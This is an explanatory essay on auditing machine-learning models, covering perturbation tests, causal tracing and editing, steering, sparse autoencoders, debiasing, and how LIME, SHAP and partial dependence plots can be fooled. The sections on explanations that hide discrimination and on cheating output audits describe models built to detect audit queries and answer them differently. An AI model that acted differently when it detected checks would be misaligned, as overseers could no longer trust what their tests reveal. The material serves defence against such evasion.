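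To test how much the method would miss, the researchers told one model to favour or penalise particular features and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected the hidden preference in 34 of 40 cases, and got the direction right every time. The method is much better than relying on an investigator's hunch, but it still can't find a preference that the language model doesn't suggest.

Writing good variations is also difficult. An automatic check rejected 42% of the suggested features because the two versions of an application also differed in other ways. Some odd combinations got through, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu religious affiliation. These are less extreme than retired children, but they also raise doubt about whether the model would treat real applicants the same way.

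In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used a planned set of input changes to distinguish between several explanations of the same behaviour. They suspected that language models sometimes respond to a question's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning. A model should answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?", but one also gave that answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

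To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers trained versions of the Olmo model on 21,606 examples in which each subject, such as countries or occupations, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, had 94% accuracy with the original wording and 93% with synonyms. Accuracy was also 93% with antonyms, which should have changed the answer. It fell to 40% when the researchers kept the question's subject but used another subject's sentence pattern.

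No single result would have been convincing, but together they suggest that the model depended on the sentence pattern. A new pattern shouldn't have mattered if the model had simply memorised that Paris goes with France, and the antonyms should have reduced its accuracy if it had relied on particular words. The pattern isn't a complete explanation, because accuracy was only 13% with random words in the same pattern. The Paris question is therefore an extreme case. Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in some commercial models, including GPT-4o, but couldn't confirm the cause without knowing what data the developers had used for training.

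### How many queries an auditor needs

An auditor may have to pay for each query, or the model's owner may limit how many she can make. Suppose she wants to know whether the model ever uses postcode, and swapping the postcode would change its decision for 1% of applicants. She would need to test about 300 randomly chosen applicants to have a 95% chance of finding at least one change.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked in *XAudit* whether explanations could reduce this number. The owner answers each query with a decision and an explanation, such as a counterfactual, the closest possible input that would get a different decision. They proved that a single counterfactual is enough if the model is a linear classifier, which approves people when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold.

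To see why, suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 2 × income + tenure is more than 4. An applicant with income 1 and tenure 1 scores 3. The smallest change that wins approval, the counterfactual, raises income by slightly more than 0.4 and tenure by slightly more than 0.2. These changes are in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the weights. If the application also includes a numerical rating of the postcode and the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, the rating's weight must be zero, so no change of postcode could alter a decision.

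Other explanations help the auditor less. An anchor describes a region around the applicant in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, she learns nothing from anchors that she couldn't have learned from the decisions alone, although in experiments they usually saved many queries. If the model is a decision tree, its owner can reveal the path that led to each decision, but in the worst case the number of queries the auditor needs grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

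The result for counterfactuals is impressive, but it requires the auditor to know that the model is linear, and neural networks generally aren't. For the lender that refuses anyone with either flag, the closest approved version of an applicant with only a branch flag would have the same postcode, so the counterfactual wouldn't show that postcode flags affect decisions about other people. Yadav and colleagues also assume that the owner gives truthful explanations, which an owner with something to hide might not do.

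### Dependence without a mechanism

Input perturbation does better than a bias audit on the four tests set out earlier. Swapping the postcode on an application gives information about the model itself, because the result doesn't depend on who else applies. Summaries such as permutation importance and SHAP are exceptions, because they also reflect the data the tester used.

Swapping an input shows a dependence of the kind that Woodward asks for, but not the steps between the input and the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they can show that a feature shifts decisions, but that tracing the exact causal route would take more than black-box tests. Premise 2 is therefore false of input perturbation if a dependence is enough to answer "why", and true if the answer has to be a mechanism.

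A tester can try almost any case she thinks of, including ones unlike any past applicant, but one swap is reliable evidence only about the applicant it was tried on. Most people can understand a result like "you would have been approved at another address". Shapley values are easier to misread, since an applicant who sees that a flag has a share of one half still can't tell whether removing it would help.

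These methods mainly serve to find faults in a model and predict where it will fail. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2018) says that researchers often don't distinguish clearly between interpreting a model and debugging it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes counterfactuals as especially useful for safety because they test a model on cases unlike those in the usual test data.

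Lipton describes a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The prediction probably fitted the hospital's records, because doctors treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might lose the treatment that had kept them alive. A tester could discover the problem by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. She wouldn't need to know how the model calculated the risk, but she would need to know that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia.

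## Does changing the model show that anyone understands it?

A tester who edits an applicant's postcode leaves the model unchanged, but engineers often change the model itself. Sometimes they do this to correct bad behaviour, and sometimes to test an idea about how the model works. The same change can serve either purpose, so a successful change doesn't by itself show that anyone understands the model.

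### Five ways to change a model

The small network described earlier adds the activations of two units, max(0, 0.98x) and max(0, −1.01x), so for the input −3 it returns 3.03 instead of 3. An engineer could change it in several ways.

- To retrain it, she runs the training program on more examples, such as −3 with the answer 3, or on different ones.
- To edit a weight, she replaces −1.01 with −1. The output for −3 becomes exactly 3.
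- To ablate the second unit, she sets its activation to zero while the network runs. The output for −3 falls to 0, while the output for 3 stays at 2.94.
- To prune the unit, she removes it for good. Engineers prune parts that a model can do without, or that seem to do harm.
- To steer the network, she adds something to its activations during a run. Adding 1 to the second activation raises the output for −3 to 4.03.

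Ablation is a more useful experiment than retraining. If she thinks the second unit handles only negative inputs, she can predict both results, the 0 and the unchanged 2.94, before she ablates the unit.

Suppose the lender wants to raise its impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. Its engineers retrain the model, favouring versions with a smaller gap between the groups, until it approves 240 applicants from group B and still approves 300 from group A. The ratio is then 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. The engineers only had to count approvals after each attempt, and they may not know why the ratio was 0.70.

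An engineer who suspects that the lender uses Model 1 could disconnect the postcode input. If she is right, the model will have nothing left to distinguish applicants by and will give them all the same decision. If the lender uses Model 2, the decisions will stay the same. The test wouldn't help any applicants, but it would show her what the model relies on.

### Alice and Bob

In 2015, Google's new photo app labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Stephen Casper, who led the paper on black-box audits, based a parable on the incident in *EIS II*, a post in a blog series on interpretability for engineers.

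In the parable, two researchers try to fix the classifier. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, works hard to identify neurons and weights that seem to process the faces and bodies of humans and gorillas, and she publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model following her hypothesis, it starts classifying many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks through the training images, notices that very few show Black people, and suggests adding more that do and retraining the model. This mostly solves the problem, without side effects.

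Casper uses the story to argue that engineers shouldn't treat interpretability as separate from their other tools. The story shows that a repair can succeed without anyone explaining the mechanism. But Casper chose how it ends, so it isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach beats Alice's.

Bob also understood more than the story suggests. He had found a probable cause of the mistakes in the training data, as Obermeyer and colleagues found one in the label that the hospital program had learned to predict. If he predicted that adding photographs of Black people would reduce the mistakes, and it did, he had evidence about why the model made them. The edit based on Alice's work didn't repair the model, but it was a useful experiment because it revealed an error that she hadn't found with her five kinds of evidence.

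Google's reported fix was cruder than either approach. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former employees said, much as Bob did, that the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. But the fix users saw was a block on the word "gorilla". For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched a collection of 40,000 images and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed it had blocked those terms. When The New York Times repeated the test five years later, the app still couldn't find a gorilla, and a Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

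The block prevented the insult, and nobody needed to understand the classifier to impose the block. Because of the block, outsiders also can't tell whether Google ever fixed the classifier.

### Bias that survived its removal

A change inside a model can be superficial too. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two attempts to remove gender bias from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Vectors trained on ordinary text pick up stereotypes. One well-known set completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

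Earlier researchers had measured the gender bias of a word w as

w · (he − she)

which is larger the more the word's vector points towards "he" and away from "she". One team set this quantity to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, as "mother" is. Another team trained new vectors that concentrated information about gender in a single number, which users could then discard. By the researchers' own measure, both methods greatly reduced the bias.

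To see what they missed, suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, and the first is the gender measure. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.9) and "captain" is (0.5, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero removes all the measured bias. But the second number is still positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for "captain", so anyone can still sort the words by their old stereotypes.

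Gonen and Goldberg found this pattern in the real vectors. They took the 1,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased, and had a program divide them into two clusters without giving it any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested whether it could predict the original bias of 4,000 others, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

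| Method | Clusters match gender: ordinary vectors | After debiasing | Classifier accuracy: ordinary vectors | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the gender measure to zero | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Training new vectors | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

They concluded that the gender measure indicates bias but does not determine it. The earlier teams had a partly correct idea of how the vectors represented gender. They judged their repair by a measure based on the same idea, and took its success as a sign that the bias was gone.

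These results show that the information was still there, but not that any program would use it. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program for screening CVs could learn to favour men from such cues, but they did not test one. Methods for removing a concept have improved since 2019. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes one, but warns that removing too little can give "a false sense of protection" and that the method does not guarantee fairness.

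### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers who knew where a network stored a fact would expect that to be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located facts with a method called causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
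2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" and run it again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the original activations at one layer and its neighbours.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share that returns:

(restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy)

For example, if restoring a layer brought the probability back to 0.50, the effect would be 0.499 ÷ 0.922, or about 0.54. A large effect suggests that the layer's activations carry the fact.

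The researchers then used ROME, which edits weights in a single layer, to insert false answers, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. For 652 facts the model knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked.

The tracing effect and the success of the edit were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

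One reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and in those tests tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored at that layer. In their view, tracing still shows where the activations carry a fact, but the best place to intervene may be elsewhere.

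In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem in research on truthfulness. They studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, components that pass information between words. Earlier researchers picked out the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by steering them. When Wang and Veitch applied the same steering to random heads, it worked much less well, which made the chosen 16 seem special.

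But the steering method used the same activation statistics that were used to choose the heads, so it may have favoured those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these stronger edits, random sets of 16 heads were often as good as the chosen set, and about as good as retraining without restricting the changes to particular heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and 5 of them were as effective on their own. If someone had tested only one of those five, it would have looked like the place where the model represents truth.

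Later results on tracing are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in one model, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.33 in another. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. Tracing may still be a useful guide for some models, but an engineer has to check it against edits.

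### Reducing bias in hiring

The research on hiring is more encouraging. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared two ways of making language models screen job applicants fairly. They either told the model not to discriminate, which changes only its input, or edited its activations.

The researchers wrote four instructions against bias. The instructions worked well in simple tests, where the model saw little more than a CV, and four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points. Average gaps across all the models and settings reached 12 points and consistently favoured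 Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

Other studies also find that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in Japanese hiring tests even when told to disregard names and gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), such instructions reduced bias only partly. The instructions also made the models' answers less like those they gave without information about race or gender.

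For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks recorded a model's activations on texts about people of different races, and averaged them for each group. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction, u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model runs, the edit replaces each set of activations v with

v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose White applicants average 5 along this direction and Black applicants average 1. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, 3. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer.

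This cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge, by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for the worst affected. A simpler edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give valid answers.

The edit is also evidence about how the models work. The researchers calculated the directions from short artificial texts in which names and similar cues signalled race. They then tried the edit on real CVs that had no such cues but listed membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The edit reduced the bias there too, as we would expect if the models represent race in much the same way however they infer it, and if that representation affects their decisions.

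But the researchers fixed the bias without knowing why the company details had brought it back. They suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, so they removed it and ran the test again. The bias stayed about the same size.

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) got less general results from pruning in *Breaking Down Bias*. They asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 what a buyer should offer for various products, and it suggested lower prices when the seller had a name typical of Black Americans. The difference in average price, divided by the standard deviation, was −0.59. They then pruned neurons that strongly influenced the answer for Black names but not for White ones.

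| Where they found the neurons to prune | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| Other products | −0.20 |
| Other situations, such as financial decisions | −0.37 |

Pruning worked almost perfectly on the product the researchers had used to choose the neurons, and much less well elsewhere. That might satisfy a company with one narrow use for the model, but it counts against the idea that a few "bias neurons" cause racial bias everywhere, at least in this model. We can't tell whether the same would be true of the models that Karvonen and Marks edited, because the two studies used different tasks and methods, and the biases they found were in opposite directions.

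A change that fixes one problem in a model may also cause others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that reducing one bias, such as gender bias, will affect others, such as religious bias, because models represent these concepts in overlapping ways. Someone who measured only the bias they meant to reduce would miss these effects.

### Sparse autoencoders

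*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Pruning one may therefore affect more than the engineer intended. Many researchers have tried to get around this problem with sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the model being studied. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the original from that list as closely as possible. Because it can use only a few numbers at a time, each one tends to stand for something fairly specific. Researchers call these numbers features, and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. To steer the model, they raise or lower a feature, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the model on the result.

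Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used this method on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They looked for the feature that best predicted a patient's race from hospital notes, and found one that responded to "African American" and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they raised this feature, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a similar feature for White patients had little effect.

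The experiment gives good evidence that the feature can affect the models' judgements. When asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made 88% of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and ablating the feature reduced it to 46%. But in more realistic tasks, such as assessing risks from a patient's notes, ablation did not reliably reduce bias.

A feature's label may not fit new data. In the same study, one feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves. Lee and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, failed to generalise to ordinary web pages. The features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. If nearly all the engineers in that data are men, a single feature may stand for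 both "engineer" and "man", and steering it may have unexpected effects when the text is about a woman engineer.

However, bad labels may explain some of the poor results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering with these features worked as well as a light form of retraining, which had previously done much better, when the labels were chosen with a better method.

### "Doctor" or "male"?

Even when steering works as intended, it may not show what a component represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, and the model chose the masculine. In their example, researchers find a neuron that controls this choice, and the model writes "el" when the neuron is active.

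Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", it only passes on the gender the model has already determined, so it wouldn't prove that the model is biased, although the model still might be.

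Switching the neuron off doesn't help decide between these readings, because both predict that the model will stop choosing "el". The researchers need to test the model on sentences unlike the training data, for which the readings make different predictions.

| Test | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off for "The doctor lost a stethoscope" | "El" disappears | "El" disappears |
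| "The doctor hurt herself" | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
| "The nurse hurt himself" | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |

An engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know what the neuron represents. If it represents "male", disabling it could make the model mistranslate sentences about men, and whatever led the model to associate doctors with men would still be there.

### Predicting the effect first

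An intervention supports an interpretation when someone stated the interpretation beforehand and used it to correctly predict what the intervention would do. The prediction also must not follow from rival interpretations. "Switching off this neuron will remove 'el'" fails that second condition. So does "editing these 16 heads will make the model more truthful", because editing random heads would often work just as well.

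Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar process for research on networks, in which researchers divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal. On this definition, a repair can show understanding only if it draws on knowledge of the mechanism. Alice's edit would have qualified if it had worked, but Bob's retraining would not, although he correctly identified a cause.

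Researchers don't always predict what changing a model will do. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) observes that they usually measure the reliability of steering only after doing it, and tries to forecast the side effects from properties of each feature. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of repairs to AI agents, shows why predictions are worth writing down. The researchers recorded theirs before each run, and the results refuted two of their own rules. They also found no easy way to tell in advance whether editing a given part of a model would work better than training the model to imitate corrected behaviour.

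So premise 2's claim that model tweaking only changes what a model does is true of the lender's retraining and Google's block, but not of an experiment such as disconnecting the postcode input, where the engineer knows beforehand what each of the two possible models would do.

Most tweaking is meant as repair, and a repair doesn't have to meet the standard for an experiment. The lender's engineers can judge their repair by approval rates, repayments and decisions about new applicants, even if they can't explain it. But the less they understand why it worked, the more of these checks they need, and the more often they must repeat them as the applicants change.

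## Are explanation methods more reliable than audits?

Explanation methods do not necessarily reveal more about a model than audits do, despite their name. An explanation can be wrong, and a company can manipulate one without changing how it treats its customers. Regulators sometimes rely on these methods. For example, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a US body, expects insurers that set prices with certain machine learning models to supply plots of how each input affects the predictions.

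### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "explanation" to mean a separate, simpler model that imitates a black box. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If an explanation agreed with the lender's model 90% of the time, it would be wrong for 100 of the 1,000 applicants, and none of them could tell whether theirs was wrong.

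Her more important point is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Suppose the lender uses Model 1, and someone explains its decisions with Model 2. The explanation fits all 1,000 decisions, but it is false because Model 1 ignores income and job tenure.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether people will reoffend. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could fit well even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would make them a kind of output analysis.

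For important decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly. One of these predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1% of those entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

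This is a strong argument against buying a black box when simple rules would work as well, and Rudin finds that they often do for data such as criminal records and loan applications. It is less useful to an auditor examining a black box that a company already uses.

The claim that explanations *must* be wrong also goes too far. The small network described using Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's scheme has an exact description in simpler words. It multiplies positive inputs by 0.98 and negative ones by −1.01. Rudin would say that such a network was interpretable all along, but then her claim is true only because she doesn't count a model with a simple, exact description as a black box. An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. If Model 1 refuses an applicant, the explanation that she would have succeeded with another postcode may be exactly correct.

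### A defence of approximate explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can produce knowledge even though they are approximate. Scientists often learn from models that deliberately simplify the world. Oh asks for "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within stated and tested limits.

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease, and an explanation method identifies the measurements that seem to matter most. These measurements may suggest a hypothesis about the biology, which researchers can check against other evidence. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, they have learned something about the disease, even if the explanation describes the model imperfectly.

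Oh also points out that people trust human experts, who often reconstruct their reasoning after the fact. However, an expert's good record is a reason to trust her decisions but doesn't show that she explains them accurately. An admissions officer might reliably choose strong students and still be wrong about why she chose them.

The defence is narrower than its title suggests. Oh considers only accessible models used in science and excludes proprietary systems, generative models and explanation methods that do no better than chance. The last exclusion matters because Oh cites research in which many popular methods did no better than chance.

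A lender's secret model falls outside these limits, but an auditor can still apply the requirement to test explanations. If the lender says the model uses only income and job tenure, the auditor can change the postcode on some applications and see whether the decisions change. Rudin's objection is strongest against explanations that nobody has tested this way.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

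LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots all query a model on altered inputs, many of which describe people who couldn't exist. Borgonovo and colleagues showed that these inputs can accidentally produce absurd results. A dishonest company can also exploit the methods by building a model that recognises unusual inputs and treats them differently.

Suppose a lender's model refuses every real applicant under 25. A tester takes the application of a 60-year-old who has spent 35 years in the same job and changes the age to 20, leaving everything else the same. If the model approves impossible applications like this one, the test will wrongly suggest that age makes no difference.

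*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2019) demonstrated this against both methods. Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt the paper's models to test a defence in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023). One model decided whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending purely by whether they were Black, but used a meaningless feature whenever a query looked artificial. Across three datasets, the versions designed to fool LIME gave real people the discriminatory answer at least 99% of the time, and those designed to fool SHAP did so 83% to 99% of the time.

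The model that predicted reoffending rated nearly every Black defendant as high risk and hardly anyone else, so a bias audit would have detected the bias immediately by comparing the two groups' rates. The explanation methods, which should have revealed what the model relied on, did worse than that comparison.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, did something similar to partial dependence plots. Suppose an insurer's model predicts 20 claims a year for every 100 real drivers aged 20, compared with 11 for drivers of all ages. When a tester sets everyone's age to 20, perhaps a quarter of the resulting records are believable, and the rest describe 20-year-olds with decades of driving experience. If the model predicts 8 claims per 100 for the impossible drivers, the average is

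¼ × 20 + ¾ × 8 = 11

The plot is then level with the overall average at age 20, although the model still predicts far more claims for real young drivers.

The researchers tried this on about 100,000 French car insurance records, where a driver's age was closely correlated with years of holding a licence (0.92). They made the plots for age and car value look almost flat. The method also hid the effects of age and race on fewer than 6,000 COMPAS records, even though no other input had a correlation with age stronger than 0.58.

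Weak correlations between inputs were enough. In a simulation with six inputs, where each pair had a correlation of only 0.3, the researchers made an important input look irrelevant and an irrelevant one look important while leaving 92.09% of the original predictions unchanged. The change also distorted permutation importance, which they hadn't set out to manipulate.

Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair. In an article for the Wharton business school, Huang and Hooker, both experts on explanation methods, recommend checking the model's actual outputs for groups of real customers. This amounts to using a bias audit to check explanation methods.

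### Catching a disguised model

In Carmichael and Scheirer's defence, the auditor herself collects records of real people. She gets the model's decisions about them, and then about the artificial people that LIME or SHAP creates. For each artificial person, a program finds the most similar real people and checks whether the model treated them the same way. If the model treats artificial people much less consistently than real ones, it may be disguised.

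The program turns this difference into a score, and the auditor suspects cheating if the score is above some threshold. In the experiments, some thresholds caught every disguised model without flagging any honest one. With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. With LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME creates odder people and even honest models treat them inconsistently. A real auditor wouldn't know the right threshold in advance, so the result for LIME is much less reassuring.

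The defence can also discard suspicious queries and replace them with more ordinary ones. When Carmichael and Scheirer did this for the model that predicts reoffending, race reappeared among the most important features. The program worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS records.

Xin and colleagues suggest that partial dependence plots include a line for each person as well as the average. On the COMPAS data, the individual lines revealed that something was wrong, but only when all of them were plotted. Plotting only the lines for the 10th and 90th percentiles hid most of the evidence. A regulator who could read the insurer's code might find the disguise more directly, but the researchers acknowledge that they assumed she couldn't.

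### Output audits can fail too

Companies can also cheat on output audits. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes companies that justify unfair decisions with fair-looking explanations, give the auditor a biased sample, or answer the auditor's queries differently from ordinary queries. It also considers an auditor who secretly helps the company.

The lender could easily raise its impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 if it recognised the auditor's queries. It would only need to falsely report 30 of its 290 refusals in group B as approvals, while still refusing those 30 people loans.

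*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies this kind of cheating and proposes that auditors compare the answers with what they already know. If the auditor obtained refusal letters from 30 randomly chosen people among the 290, she would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one whom the lender had refused in reality but approved in the audit.

To fool an audit of real decisions, the lender has to lie about what it decided, and applicants may have letters that prove the lie. It can fool an explanation method without lying about any decision, because its model really does give those outputs for the unusual inputs that the method tests.

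Honest mistakes can also spoil an output audit. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor who doesn't know who uses a system can get a biased estimate of its fairness. If the lender's auditor invented applicants and gave both groups the same mix of postcodes, Model 1 would approve both groups at equal rates, and she would miss the gap of 18 percentage points.

The statistics can also be wrong. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) examines car insurance prices from 34 companies in Illinois. The usual test for discrimination assumes that prices vary partly at random, but an insurer's program always gives the same price to the same customer. Its formula therefore overstates the standard error, which measures how much a result could vary by chance. The corrected standard error was 92% smaller on average. A correction that large turns an effect of half a standard error, which is too small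 to distinguish from chance, into one of more than six standard errors.

In proxy discrimination, a neutral-looking factor stands in for race. The usual formula showed no evidence of it at any of the 34 companies, but the corrected formula showed evidence at all 34. Drivers in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more per year than drivers in White zip codes with comparable risk.

These results don't prove that any particular company discriminates. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang, who presented the research, warned that the data consisted of neighbourhood averages and inferred demographics. When the researchers allowed for tolerably small differences, 16 of the 34 companies met both of their fairness standards. But the results show that an auditor can reach the wrong verdict from accurate outputs, so output audits are not a safe standard for judging explanations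 unless someone checks the audits too.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Even when nobody cheats, an explanation method may find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, 50,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives.

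*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It collects cases in which explanation methods gave plausible results for networks with random weights, which had not learned anything. Maps of important pixels still looked sensible after researchers randomised a network's weights, and sparse autoencoders found what looked like meaningful features in random networks. Some methods that intervene on a network's internals failed in the same way. An explanation based on a model's internals may therefore not describe anything the model has learned.

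In their own demonstration, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A small classifier trained on the activations could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. This works because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a classifier can learn which numbers go with "terrible".

The remedy they propose is to apply the same method to several copies of the network with random weights, and to accept a finding only if the trained network does clearly better. They calculate

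p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) ÷ (number of random copies + 1)

A small p means the result is unlikely to come from the method alone. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy does as well as the trained network, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three findings about what language models represent, using 20 random copies each time.

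| What the classifier predicted from activations | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | Every layer did better | No layer was clearly better |
| Each word's part of speech | Many layers did better, especially the middle ones | Only the middle layers were clearly better |
| The location of a named place | Every layer did better | The final layers were clearly better |

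The test ruled out some findings as false but not others, so it doesn't justify dismissing all research on internals. It also sets a low bar, as the researchers say themselves. A result can pass because the network has learned something, even if it never uses that information. An outside auditor who can only query a model can't run this version of the test because she can't randomise the weights.

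Méloux and colleagues trace the deeper problem to questions that the evidence can't settle. The lender's 1,000 decisions are enough to calculate the approval gap, but not to determine which rule produced them, because at least two rules fit them perfectly. Statisticians call a question identifiable if enough data of the right kind would leave only one answer.

They propose that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. For example, someone might judge an explanation of the lender's model by the share of decisions it predicts wrongly. If the lender uses Model 1, Model 2 still predicts all 1,000 past decisions correctly. But if the tester adds the 90 applications with swapped postcodes, on which the two models disagree, Model 2 is wrong about 90 of the 1,090 cases, or 8.3%. Where several explanations still fit, researchers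 should report that uncertainty instead of choosing one.

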